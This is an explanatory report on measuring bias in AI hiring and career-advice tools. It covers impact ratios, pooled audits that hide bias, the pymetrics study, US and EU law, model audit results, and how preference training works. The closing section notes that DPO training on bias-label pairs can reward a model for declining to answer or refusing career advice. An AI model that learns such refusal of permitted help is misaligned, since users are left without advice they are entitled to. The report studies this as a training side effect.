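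The ratio alone is unreliable when few people apply. If a tool recommends three of five men and two of five women, the ratio is 0.67, but one more successful woman would bring it to 1. Investigators therefore also ask whether chance could explain the gap, for example with a z-test:

z = difference between the selection rates / √[p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the selection rate of the two groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group. A z of 1.96 or more counts as significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

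Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for a finance job, and a tool recommends 30 of the Black applicants and 50 of the White ones. The impact ratio is 30/50 = 0.6. The two groups together have a selection rate of 0.4, so:

z = 0.20 / √[0.4 × 0.6 × (1/100 + 1/100)] ≈ 2.9

The tool fails both parts of the test. If each group had only 20 applicants and the rates were the same, the ratio would still be 0.6, but z would fall to 1.3 and the gap could easily be due to chance. Very large groups cause the opposite problem. If each group had 10,000 applicants, and 50 per cent of one group and 48 per cent of the other got through, z would be 2.8, but the ratio would be 0.96 and the rule would not flag the tool.

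The rule is also lenient towards tools that recommend nearly everybody. A tool that recommends 95 per cent of men and 80 per cent of women has a ratio of 0.84 and passes, although it rejects women four times as often as men.

### How pooling hides bias

Now suppose the same tool also screens people for a warehouse job, again with 100 applicants from each group:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
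|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Finance job | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both jobs | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

The tool fails the test in both jobs, disadvantaging White applicants at the warehouse and Black applicants in finance, but an auditor who saw only the last row would find nothing wrong. Black applicants' high selection rate at the warehouse doesn't help a Black accountant who doesn't get an interview.

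Pooling can also produce a gap that does not exist in any single job. For example, a tool might recommend 80 per cent of each group for one job and 20 per cent of each group for another. If 80 of 100 White applicants try for the first job, 80 of 100 Black applicants try for the second, and the rest of each group try for the other job, the pooled rates are 68 per cent for White applicants and 32 per cent for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.47.

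### Four million applications

Researchers can rarely check real hiring decisions for bias, because employers and vendors hold the data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from one vendor, pymetrics, for December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The vendor could remove confidential company information from the paper but could not veto the findings.

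The company's tools score applicants on how they play 12 or 16 short online games, which measure traits such as planning ability, trust and willingness to take risks. The tools are not language models and don't read CVs. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current staff in the role from random people in the pymetrics database. Applicants who play more like the staff score higher, and the model recommends anyone who scores above 0.5. On average, the models recommended 58.2 per cent of a position's applicants. Employers made the final decisions, but the researchers assume that applicants without a recommendation were very likely to be rejected, because there were about 2,400 applications per position.

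When all the applications were pooled, every racial group passed. The selection rate for Black applicants was 90 per cent of the rate for White applicants, which matches the vendor's earlier finding of no cause for concern. The researchers then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 people had reported their race. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit false alarms from running so many tests.

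| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions analysed | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

The affected positions drew a lot of applications, so a tenth of the positions received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Of all Black applicants, 30.70 per cent applied to at least one such position. Before the correction, 136 positions, or 17.6 per cent, showed adverse impact on Black applicants. The researchers think this higher figure may matter just as much in law, since an investigator might examine one employer without regard to the other tests.

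If Black applicants to the affected positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, the models would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications, more than a quarter of those they sent to these positions. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications. Both figures are probably a little too high, because the highest selection rate in a given position is often partly due to chance. But chance can't explain why 82 positions were flagged for Black applicants and only four for White applicants.

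Even grouping similar jobs together hid most of the adverse impact. Across computing and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.809, just above the 0.8 threshold, but one in six of the positions had adverse impact. Adverse impact by gender was much rarer, with 17 positions flagged for adverse impact against women and one against men.

The vendor had tried to prevent this. It aims to remove bias from every model it builds, and an earlier study, which it funded, found that the seven models examined had been constrained during training to avoid adverse impact. The new data can't show why the effort fell short. One possibility is that a model can meet its target on the test group but miss that target when a different mix of people applies.

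### Rejected everywhere

When many employers buy from one vendor, the same person can also face much the same assessment each time they apply. Applicants to pymetrics' clients could play the games only once every 330 days, so any new application within that time reused their old results. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model, so anyone who applied to both would have got the same score.

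Bommasani and colleagues compared how often people were turned down for every position they applied to with how often this would happen if each decision were independent. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation. If every position independently rejected the average 41.8 per cent of applicants, the figure would be about 3 per cent (a rough calculation, since rejection rates varied). Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten, 4 per cent got none. That is only about 21 people, but the rate was higher than chance at every number of applications.

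Bommasani and colleagues argue that employers' reliance on one vendor causes the excess of repeated rejections. They compare this with the earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 invented applications to large US companies, where repeated rejection was about as common as chance would predict. But that experiment used CVs designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and somebody badly suited to a type of work might be rejected by ten employers even if none of them used pymetrics. The researchers had no independent measure of applicants' ability, so they can't separate the two explanations.

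They could, however, estimate what would have happened if people had applied more widely. The vendor ran 495 of its models on the game results of 939 randomly chosen applicants, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. In a more realistic simulation, people applied only to positions that shared applicants with those they had actually applied for. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. In the real data, 84 per cent of people had applied only once.

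### What the ratios leave out

About 60 per cent of applicants had no race on record, so the researchers expect that they undercounted the positions and people affected. That seems right for the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who report their race differ from those who don't.

The study measures unequal outcomes. It doesn't test whether two people who played the games identically would get different recommendations because of race, though they probably wouldn't, since race was not an input. It also doesn't test whether the scores predict good work. If they do, some of the gaps might be defensible; otherwise, the games screened out thousands of people for no good reason.

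A language model that ranks CVs might produce larger or smaller gaps than these games do. But it could serve many employers, and a single ratio calculated across all of them could hide bias in the same way.

### What happens after a flag

A ratio below 0.8 can start an investigation in the United States, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, a claim about unequal results has three steps:

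1. The applicant shows that a particular practice caused the unequal result.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that would reduce the gap.

The federal government has changed its position on the second step. The 1978 hiring-test guidelines call for an employer to validate any procedure that has adverse impact, for example with data showing that people who score well also do the job well. The Office of Legal Counsel objects in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that validation can require up to 34 "essential" items of documentation, and that nearly every hiring practice has adverse impact on somebody. The Justice Department would presume that ordinary selection methods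 are job-related. An employer might then defend a planning game by pointing out that the job involves planning, whereas under the guidelines it would need evidence that the game measures something the job requires.

The department's main example of liability pushing employers into race-based decisions is a firefighter promotion exam in New Haven, Connecticut. White candidates did better, and the city threw out the results because it feared a lawsuit over the gap. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping them would have made it liable. In the reply that Husch Blackwell summarises, former EEOC leaders say the department relies on an opinion that Justice Scalia wrote alone and ignores how the majority reconciled the two rules.

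Under the case, an employer that finds a ratio of 0.6 would be taking a dangerous legal risk if it changed scores by race to raise the ratio. It is safer to check whether the tool measures what the job requires and to look for an equally effective method that produces a smaller gap between groups.

By December 2026, the federal government had largely retreated from enforcement. A 2025 executive order directed the EEOC to drop claims about unequal results from its enforcement work, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the agency has stopped investigating such claims. The Labor Department went further and rescinded its own rules containing the guidelines, effective 26 October, according to HR Daily Advisor. Those rules included the passage that Bommasani and colleagues cite for measuring each job separately.

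The EEOC has a separate copy of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, its agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 to rescind the main parts, effective January 2027. On that timetable, the guidelines still apply in December.

Employers could still be liable for unequal results if the guidelines were removed, because Congress wrote that liability into Title VII in 1991. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep checking for such results. Selection rates also matter to claims of deliberate discrimination, since the Justice Department accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intent.

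### Suing the vendor

The most closely watched private lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, which sells screening software, in 2023. He says he applied to more than 100 positions at companies that used the software and got no offers.

In 2024 the federal court in Northern California dismissed Derek Mobley's claim that Workday intentionally discriminated. It let his claims about unequal results continue on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers, as Labor and Employment Law Insights explains. A vendor may therefore be liable for a tool's unequal results even though its clients do the hiring.

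In May 2025, the court then allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. It found enough evidence of a "unified policy", the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants, to meet the standard for this early stage, which Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls a low bar.

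Workday next argued that the federal age-discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over unequal results. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, according to HR Dive. Judge Rita Lin disagreed, and on 6 July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Two weeks earlier, she had also let claims under California law proceed. People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) reports that Workday had objected to applying that law to people who lived and sought work elsewhere, but Lin held that it could cover what the company did at its California headquarters.

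The Justice Department's opinion has little direct bearing on the age claim because it expressly excludes age discrimination. None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools are biased. If the case reaches that question, the outcome could depend heavily on whether the figures are pooled or calculated separately for each job. Older people may apply for different jobs from younger people, so a single ratio for all of Workday's clients could hide a real gap or create a false one.

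### New York's audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required a yearly independent bias audit of automated tools used to screen people for jobs in the city. Employers that use these tools must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. Penalties start at $500, according to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026). None of these duties sets a minimum impact ratio, so the law relies mostly on publicity.

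The published figures may not be very informative. The city lets a vendor give an auditor data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that the official worked example appears to merge the data before calculating the ratios. An audit of pymetrics done that way would have shown a ratio above 0.8 for every racial group.

Many employers publish no audits. Gerchick et al. (2025) looked for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so an employer with no report may be breaking the law, may believe the law doesn't apply, or may not use such a tool.

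The city has done little to find out which. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, where the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one. The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Those are the cases where applicants most need someone else to check. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has agreed to most of the comptroller's 13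 recommendations.

By contrast, Illinois's human rights law has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notice since January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

### Europe's postponed rules

The EU's AI Act classes tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their developers and users will have duties on risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments now in force have delayed them until 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Forkast reports that the duty to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot kept its August 2026 start date.

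The four-fifths rule is American, and the racial categories in the pymetrics data follow US government definitions, so a European auditor can't copy the calculation unchanged. The auditor also needs data on which group each applicant belongs to, and European privacy law restricts its use. The amendments extend the legal basis for some processing of personal data to detect bias, which may make selection rates easier to calculate before the hiring rules take effect.

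## What do tests of recent models show in hiring and career advice?

Most evidence about language models in hiring comes from tests with invented or altered candidates, and the results seem to conflict. Some tests find bias against women or Black applicants and others find bias in their favour, occasionally in the same model. Changes in the models since 2023 may explain some of this, but the task they are given seems to matter at least as much.

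### Earlier results

In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) describe their 2024 experiment with three text-matching models. These models turn each text into a list of numbers, and software ranks CVs by how closely their numbers match those of the job description. The researchers put 80 names on 554 CVs, compared them with 571 job descriptions and selected the closest 10 per cent for each job. White-associated names did better in 85.1 per cent of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6 per cent. Men's names did better in 51.9 per cent and women's in 11.1 per cent. Black men's names never did better than White men's.

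The 85.1 per cent figure is the share of tests that favoured White names, and it doesn't measure how large their advantage was. To reflect the US population, the researchers also chose White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, so the models may have been responding partly to how common the names were.

Results were different for models that write answers. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented CVs for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. Black women scored 0.38 points higher than White men with similar records, White women scored 0.22 higher, and Black men scored 0.30 lower. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 80, about 35 per cent of applicants would get an interview. Black women's chances would be 1.7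 percentage points higher than White men's, and Black men's would be 1.4 points lower. Comparing applicants by race alone would have hidden most of these differences, because the overall gap between Black and White applicants was only 0.07 points.

The researchers later tested four more models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All five models scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than White men, according to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025).

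*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* reports that two CV-screening studies reached different conclusions about the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive gender and racial bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

### Fourteen models and one interview question

In June 2026, Gao and colleagues published a test that gave models from several years the same task of deciding whether to offer invented applicants a phone screen for entry-level jobs in the United States. All 14 models judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed by race, and 13 also judged 48,048 pairs who differed by gender. The table shows which group got more "yes" answers and by how many percentage points.

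| Model | Released | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | White 2.12 | Men 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | None clear | Women 5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | Black 0.61 | Women 1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | Black 3.01 | Women 0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | None clear | Women 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | Black 0.37* | None clear |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | None clear | Women 0.68 |
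| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | Black 1.04 | Women 2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | Black 0.70 | Women 0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | Black 0.40* | Not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | Black 1.04 | Women 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | None clear | None clear |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | Black 0.67 | Women 0.18* |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | Black 1.60 | Women 0.67 |

\* Not significant after correction for the number of tests.

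(The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.)

GPT-3.5 accepted 91 per cent of candidates in the race test, so its gap of 2.12 points meant it rejected roughly 10 per cent of those with Black names and 8 per cent of those with White names. None of the later models significantly favoured White names or men. Nine of the 13 favoured Black names, and ten of the 12 with gender results favoured women.

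Most of these gaps are small. The median of the nine race gaps is 0.70 percentage points, or seven applicants in a thousand. A name can still change far more decisions than that. GPT-oss-120b had no clear race gap, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 12 per cent of pairs. In those pairs, the White name succeeded 1,382 times and the Black name 1,421 times.

Gao and colleagues describe the results as a reversal across model generations. The later models do differ from GPT-3.5, but a single model is weak evidence about a whole generation. For gender, other tests contradict the claimed reversal. GPT-3.5 scored women higher than men in the experiment with 361,000 CVs, and a study described below found that other models from that period also favoured women in hiring decisions. It's therefore doubtful that models in 2023 generally favoured men.

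The case for a reversal on race is somewhat stronger, because the text-matching models also favoured White names. But those models are a different kind of tool. In the experiment with invented CVs, most models, including some from 2024, gave Black men lower scores. Gao and colleagues combine Black men and women in their race results, so an advantage for Black women could offset a penalty for Black men.

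The researchers also suggest that newer models are moving towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this trend: their race gap went from 2.12 points in favour of White names to 0.61 points in favour of Black names, and then to no clear gap. The other developers' models don't show the same trend. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the test, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

Nor is there much sign of a common cause behind the race and gender gaps. Gao and colleagues report that the two rise and fall together, which would fit a single change in post-training. Across the 13 models with both figures, the correlation is about 0.3, but it falls to roughly zero without GPT-3.5. (The next section looks at what post-training does.)

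The test also used only one short prompt and accepted only a one-word answer. Real prompts are longer, and their details can affect the results. Keita and colleagues cite an earlier study in which realistic hiring prompts produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, favouring Black and female candidates. Gao and colleagues also switched off the step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 models can do before answering, so an employer who leaves it on might get different results.

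One result for GPT-oss-120b looks wrong. The model answered yes for 13 per cent of candidates in the race test and 45 per cent in the gender test, although both tests used the same question and the same kind of profile. Names can hardly explain such a large difference, so something else may have changed between the two runs. The researchers don't comment on it.

### Scores and choices in other settings

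The preference for women also appears outside American-style hiring. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models score 60 CVs in the standard Japanese format, with instructions in Japanese. They tested each CV with 12 male and 12 female first names, always with the surname Sato. The models scored each CV for a senior job, such as finance manager or doctor, and for a lower-status one, such as secretary or nurse.

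Women scored 0.16 points higher than men on a ten-point scale. The models gave whole numbers, so the gap is like giving one woman in six an extra point. GPT-4o showed the strongest preference for women, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek-V3 showed a weaker preference, and Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant preference. Women also scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, although they hold only about 11 per cent of management posts in Japan.

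An instruction to ignore the candidate's name and gender made no significant difference. Removing the name almost eliminated the gap, but only because it made the male and female versions identical. This doesn't show that hiding names would work on real CVs, which contain other clues to gender. GPT-4o also refused 42 per cent of requests when a privacy marker replaced the name. The CVs were American ones that Claude had rewritten in Japanese, so their career histories may not be typical of Japan.

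Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, tested 20 models on a wider set of decisions for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank. The models chose whether a man or a woman should get something desirable, such as a promotion, a board seat or a mortgage. Rozado repeated each choice with the genders swapped, so the men and women had equally strong cases overall. The models chose the woman 56.4 per cent of the time. For undesirable outcomes, such as being laid off or evicted, they chose the man 51.3 per cent of the time, close to even. Most models showed no significant ethnic preference in the desirable decisions.

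### Which jobs the models suggest

Even if women got as many interviews as men, it would be a problem if those interviews were mainly for worse-paid jobs. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) tested for this with 332,044 ads from an Indian government job portal. They showed each ad to six small open models from 2024 and asked, without providing CVs, which of two equally qualified candidates, Mr. X or Ms. X, should get an interview.

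The overall results varied widely, with Gemma 2 choosing the woman 87.3 per cent of the time and Ministral 1.4 per cent. Three of the six models chose women more often, although the paper's abstract says that most of the models tended to favour men. Ministral's figure is misleading because the model chose almost entirely by position. When the researchers reversed the order of the two candidates, it chose the woman 99.9 per cent of the time. Averaged over both orders, three models favour women, two favour men (Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1) and Ministral is close to even.

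The models were more consistent in how they matched people to jobs. Llama 3.1, whose overall figure hardly changed with the order, chose women for 31 per cent of construction jobs and 50 per cent of personal care jobs. It also chose women more often when an ad mentioned remote work or flexible schedules, and men more often when it mentioned travel or night shifts. About 2 per cent of ads openly asked for a man or a woman, and the models usually chose the gender requested. But they still sorted men and women into different jobs when the researchers left those ads out.

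Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi then adjusted each model's threshold so that women got exactly half of the recommendations, which would satisfy an audit that checked only the overall share of women. In five of the six models, the jobs that went to women still paid less, by about 9 per cent for Llama 3.1 and Granite and nearly 50 per cent for Gemma. In Llama 3, the jobs that went to women paid more.

In *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses*, Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues (2025) asked five old Llama models to suggest work for a friend who had just lost a job. They varied the friend's pronouns and country of origin and wrote the requests in English, Spanish and German. Some models often suggested low-status jobs for women from countries such as Costa Rica and Morocco, and high-status jobs for men from Western countries. This happened even when a model's suggestions looked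 fairly balanced by gender alone or by country alone. The versions trained to follow instructions were the least biased.

Keita and colleagues found a much weaker pattern when models suggested jobs from a full CV. The first suggestion was a management job more often for men, but only by 0.5 to 2 percentage points. Some of the men's CVs contained phrases such as "senior manager", which could explain the difference.

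### Pay advice

Pay advice favored men, unlike most of the interview decisions. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, published in October, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) tested what models tell people who are about to negotiate a job offer. Their first study used 6,000 open-ended requests that stated the person's gender, age and occupation (marketing manager, IT manager or management consultant). The models recommended salaries that were $2,408 higher on average for men than for women.

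For the second study, the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and sent 80,000 requests to four models, signalling gender only through first names and pronouns. The models recommended a target salary and a range, then ranked 25 other things the person could negotiate. All four recommended higher salaries for men. The average gap was $5,820, but it was $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without Claude, the average would be about $2,500, so the size of the gap is much less certain than its direction.

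The models also gave men wider salary ranges, by $2,961 on average, which left men more room to negotiate upwards or downwards.

The advice on other terms differed just as clearly. In the first study, advice to women contained 80 per cent of the mentions of childcare support and 69 per cent of those of parental leave, while advice to men contained 89 per cent of the mentions of working with clients and 61 per cent of those of stock options. In the second study, the models ranked 10 terms higher for women and 14 higher for men. The differences were largest for remote work, parental leave and flexible hours among the terms ranked higher for women, and for stock options, relocation help and severance pay among those ranked higher for men. Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference.

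The researchers checked whether these differences followed stereotypes by asking 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with a family's breadwinner or its main carer. The more strongly people associated a term with carers, the higher the models tended to rank it for women (correlation 0.71).

If women on average care more about flexible hours, advice that mentions them first will suit more women, and one could defend it as helpful. Born and colleagues accept that the averages may differ, but they object to applying them to someone who has said nothing about their own preferences. Their objection is strongest for the salary target, because while some women would rather have flexible hours than stock options, it's hard to see whose preferences a lower target would serve.

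The research doesn't show that women who get this advice end up with less, because nobody used it in a negotiation. It also covers only three occupations and American workplaces, and the second study uses only names that suggest White people.

Keita and colleagues found a similar gap in November, when models acted as recruiters and estimated candidates' pay. Each of their five older models played both an ordinary recruiter and a senior HR expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations, the models estimated higher pay for the male version of a CV, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. Mentioning fairness training in the prompt did not reliably reduce the gap, and when the models considered the whole CV, it made a significant difference only in GPT-3.5.

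Part of this gap came from the different descriptions in the men's and women's CVs. Where the name, title and pronouns had a clear effect of their own, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. Differences by race were less consistent. For the ordinary recruiter, 19 of 30 racial comparisons were significant in GPT-3.5, but none were significant in Llama.

### The same model on different tasks

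Several models appear in more than one of these studies, so readers can compare how each did on different tasks. The table shows which gender four of these models favoured.

| Model | Phone screen (Gao) | Japanese CV score (Hoffstedde) | Pay advice (Born) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not tested | Women | Men |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No clear gap | Women | Men |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Women | No clear gap | Men |
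| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | Not tested | Men |

GPT-5.4-mini would seem the fairest of these models based on its interview decisions alone. But the three studies also used different names, jobs and prompts, so the task may not be the only reason their results differ.

Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, removed most of that uncertainty by asking the same models about the same 120 CVs. They asked separately how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them and how much to pay them. Across the models, women were 14 per cent more likely than men to be recommended for hiring, and nearly all the models rated women as more qualified. But every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average. The pay gap was below three cents on the dollar across all industries, although one model's gap reached 11 cents in consulting. The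 paper comes from a 2024 master's thesis and covers older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the split between hiring and pay is not new.

The next table summarises the main results. Model dates are approximate.

| Study | Task | Group signal | Models from | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Match CVs to job ads | Name | 2024 or earlier | White people, usually men |
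| An and colleagues, with VoxDev | Score CVs | Name | 2023–24 | Women; Black men did worst in most models |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Rate and hire | Name or pronouns | 2023–24 | Women |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Set pay | Name or pronouns | 2023–24 | Men in most models |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Choose a man or a woman for each ad | Mr. or Ms. | 2024 | Depends on the model; women usually got lower-paid jobs |
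| Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues | Suggest jobs | Pronouns and country | 2023–24 | Men from Western countries in some models |
| Gao and colleagues | Offer a phone screen | Name | 2023 | White people and men |
| Gao and colleagues | Offer a phone screen | Name | 2024–26 | Black people and women, or no clear gap |
| Rozado | Choose between two people | Stated gender and name | January 2026 or earlier | Women, slightly |
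| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Score Japanese CVs | First name | 2024–26 | Women in four of five models |
| Born and colleagues | Advise on pay | Stated gender, or name and pronouns | 2024–26 | Men |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimate pay | Name, title, pronouns and descriptions | 2023–24 | Men |

The task predicts the direction of gender bias better than the model's age does. Models that judged a CV mostly favoured women or neither gender, whether they came from 2023 or 2026, while models that named a salary mostly favoured men. For race, there are too few comparable tests of pay advice to say whether bias differs between these tasks in the same way.

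### Why the task changes the answer

A model's bias can look larger when it has to choose between candidates than when it scores each one separately, because a forced choice can reveal a slight preference that separate scores miss. In an earlier study that Rozado describes, models chose women more often when they compared two CVs but treated men and women almost equally when they rated each CV alone.

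Which racial group does best may depend on whether a model scores CVs or ranks them. In *FAIRE* (2025), GPT-4o clearly favoured Asian candidates when it scored CVs one at a time. When it ranked them, Black candidates did well, with an average rank of 2.6, compared with 3.8 for Native American candidates (lower is better).

Women get better scores but lower salaries, and the information each question calls for is a more likely explanation than the form of the answer. A CV contains most of what a model needs to judge whether somebody is qualified, and two identical CVs deserve the same score. But it usually doesn't include pay, so the model has to guess from what it has learned about similar people. Women in the United States earn less than men, at 84 cents to the dollar for full-time workers according to Gerszberg and colleagues. A model could reproduce part of that gap without rating women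 as any less able.

The Indian and Japanese results fit this explanation. In the Indian test, the models had no CVs and little except the job ad and the candidates' titles to go on, and they sorted people along traditional lines. In the Japanese test, the models had full CVs and scored women higher, even for management jobs that men usually hold. If they had been predicting whom Japanese companies would hire, they would probably have favoured men.

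Developers may also have paid more attention to discrimination in hiring than to differences in advice. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that models may overcompensate when a question looks like a test of bias. A request to accept or reject a named applicant looks more like such a test than a request for help with a job offer. None of these studies shows what happens inside the models, so both explanations remain guesses.

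The opposite biases don't cancel out in practice. A slightly higher score helps a woman only if the employer uses the model and her application is close to the cut-off. Advice to ask for lower pay can affect any woman who asks a chatbot what salary to ask for, even if her employer never used AI to screen her.

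## How do labels change a model, and does the labelled bias fall?

If a chatbot tells women to ask for lower salaries, its developer can have annotators label those answers and then train the model on the labels. There are three common ways to do this, and in each the model can learn more from the labels than the annotators intended.

### From a flagged answer to a changed model

In the earlier example, the chatbot suggested part-time payroll assistant jobs to a payroll worker who had led a team for three years and was expecting a baby. An annotator flagged the answer. Somebody then wrote a better one, telling her to apply for payroll manager jobs, ask for 10 per cent more than she earns now and check her maternity leave before changing jobs.

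Supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce each word of the corrected answer in response to the woman's message. It doesn't use the flagged answer, so the model gets no direct signal about what was wrong with that answer.

The second method uses both answers, which together form a preference pair. From many such pairs, developers train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score. The usual training loss is:

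loss = −ln σ(score of better answer − score of worse answer)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the better answer scores much higher. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the chatbot writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. GRPO, a widely used version, compares each score with the average for the same prompt. If four answers to the payroll worker score 2, 4, 4 and 6, training makes the answer that scored 6 more likely and the one that scored 2 less likely, and it would do the same if all four scores were 10 points higher.

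Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on the pairs themselves:

loss = −ln σ(β × margin)

margin = ln[π(better) / π_ref(better)] − ln[π(worse) / π_ref(worse)]

π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. The constant β sets how quickly the loss falls as the margin grows. Paraschou and colleagues used 0.1, the value that DPO's inventors recommend.

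The two copies start out identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the corrected answer by 4 and lowers that of the flagged answer by 6. The margin is then 10, and the loss is −ln σ(1) = −ln 0.731 = 0.313.

The margin depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it would also be 10 if the corrected answer's log-probability fell by 5 and the flagged answer's fell by 15. Both answers would then become less likely, and the chatbot would more often say something else, possibly that it can't give career advice.

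### What else the model can learn from a pair

The two payroll answers differ in the seniority of the job, the hours, the advice on pay and probably the length. The pair doesn't record which of these the annotator objected to. A model might learn to take people's experience seriously, as intended. It might also learn to write longer answers, or to stop suggesting part-time work even to people who want it. If the corrected answer had left out maternity leave, the model could have learned to avoid anything to do with gender, including the useful warning.

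The pairs that Paraschou and colleagues made from BBQ, the multiple-choice bias test, favour the answer "not answerable". Half the questions are ambiguous, and for those it is the preferred answer in both pairs. For the clear questions, it is the rejected answer in one of the two pairs. Overall it is preferred in half of the pairs and rejected in a quarter, so a model could lower its loss somewhat just by declining to answer more often.

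A model may also learn from the labels to write higher-quality answers. *GenderAlign* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) contains about 8,000 pairs of answers built to reduce gender bias. For each pair, GPT-3.5 wrote a question on a gender-related topic, often a leading question, and an unbiased answer, which became the preferred one. A Llama 2 model without safety training answered the same question, and its answer became the rejected one. Three evaluators found gender bias in only 50.4 per cent of the rejected answers, but they all agreed that the preferred answers were of higher quality. About half the pairs therefore contained no gender bias to unlearn, and from those a model could only learn to write more like GPT-3.5.

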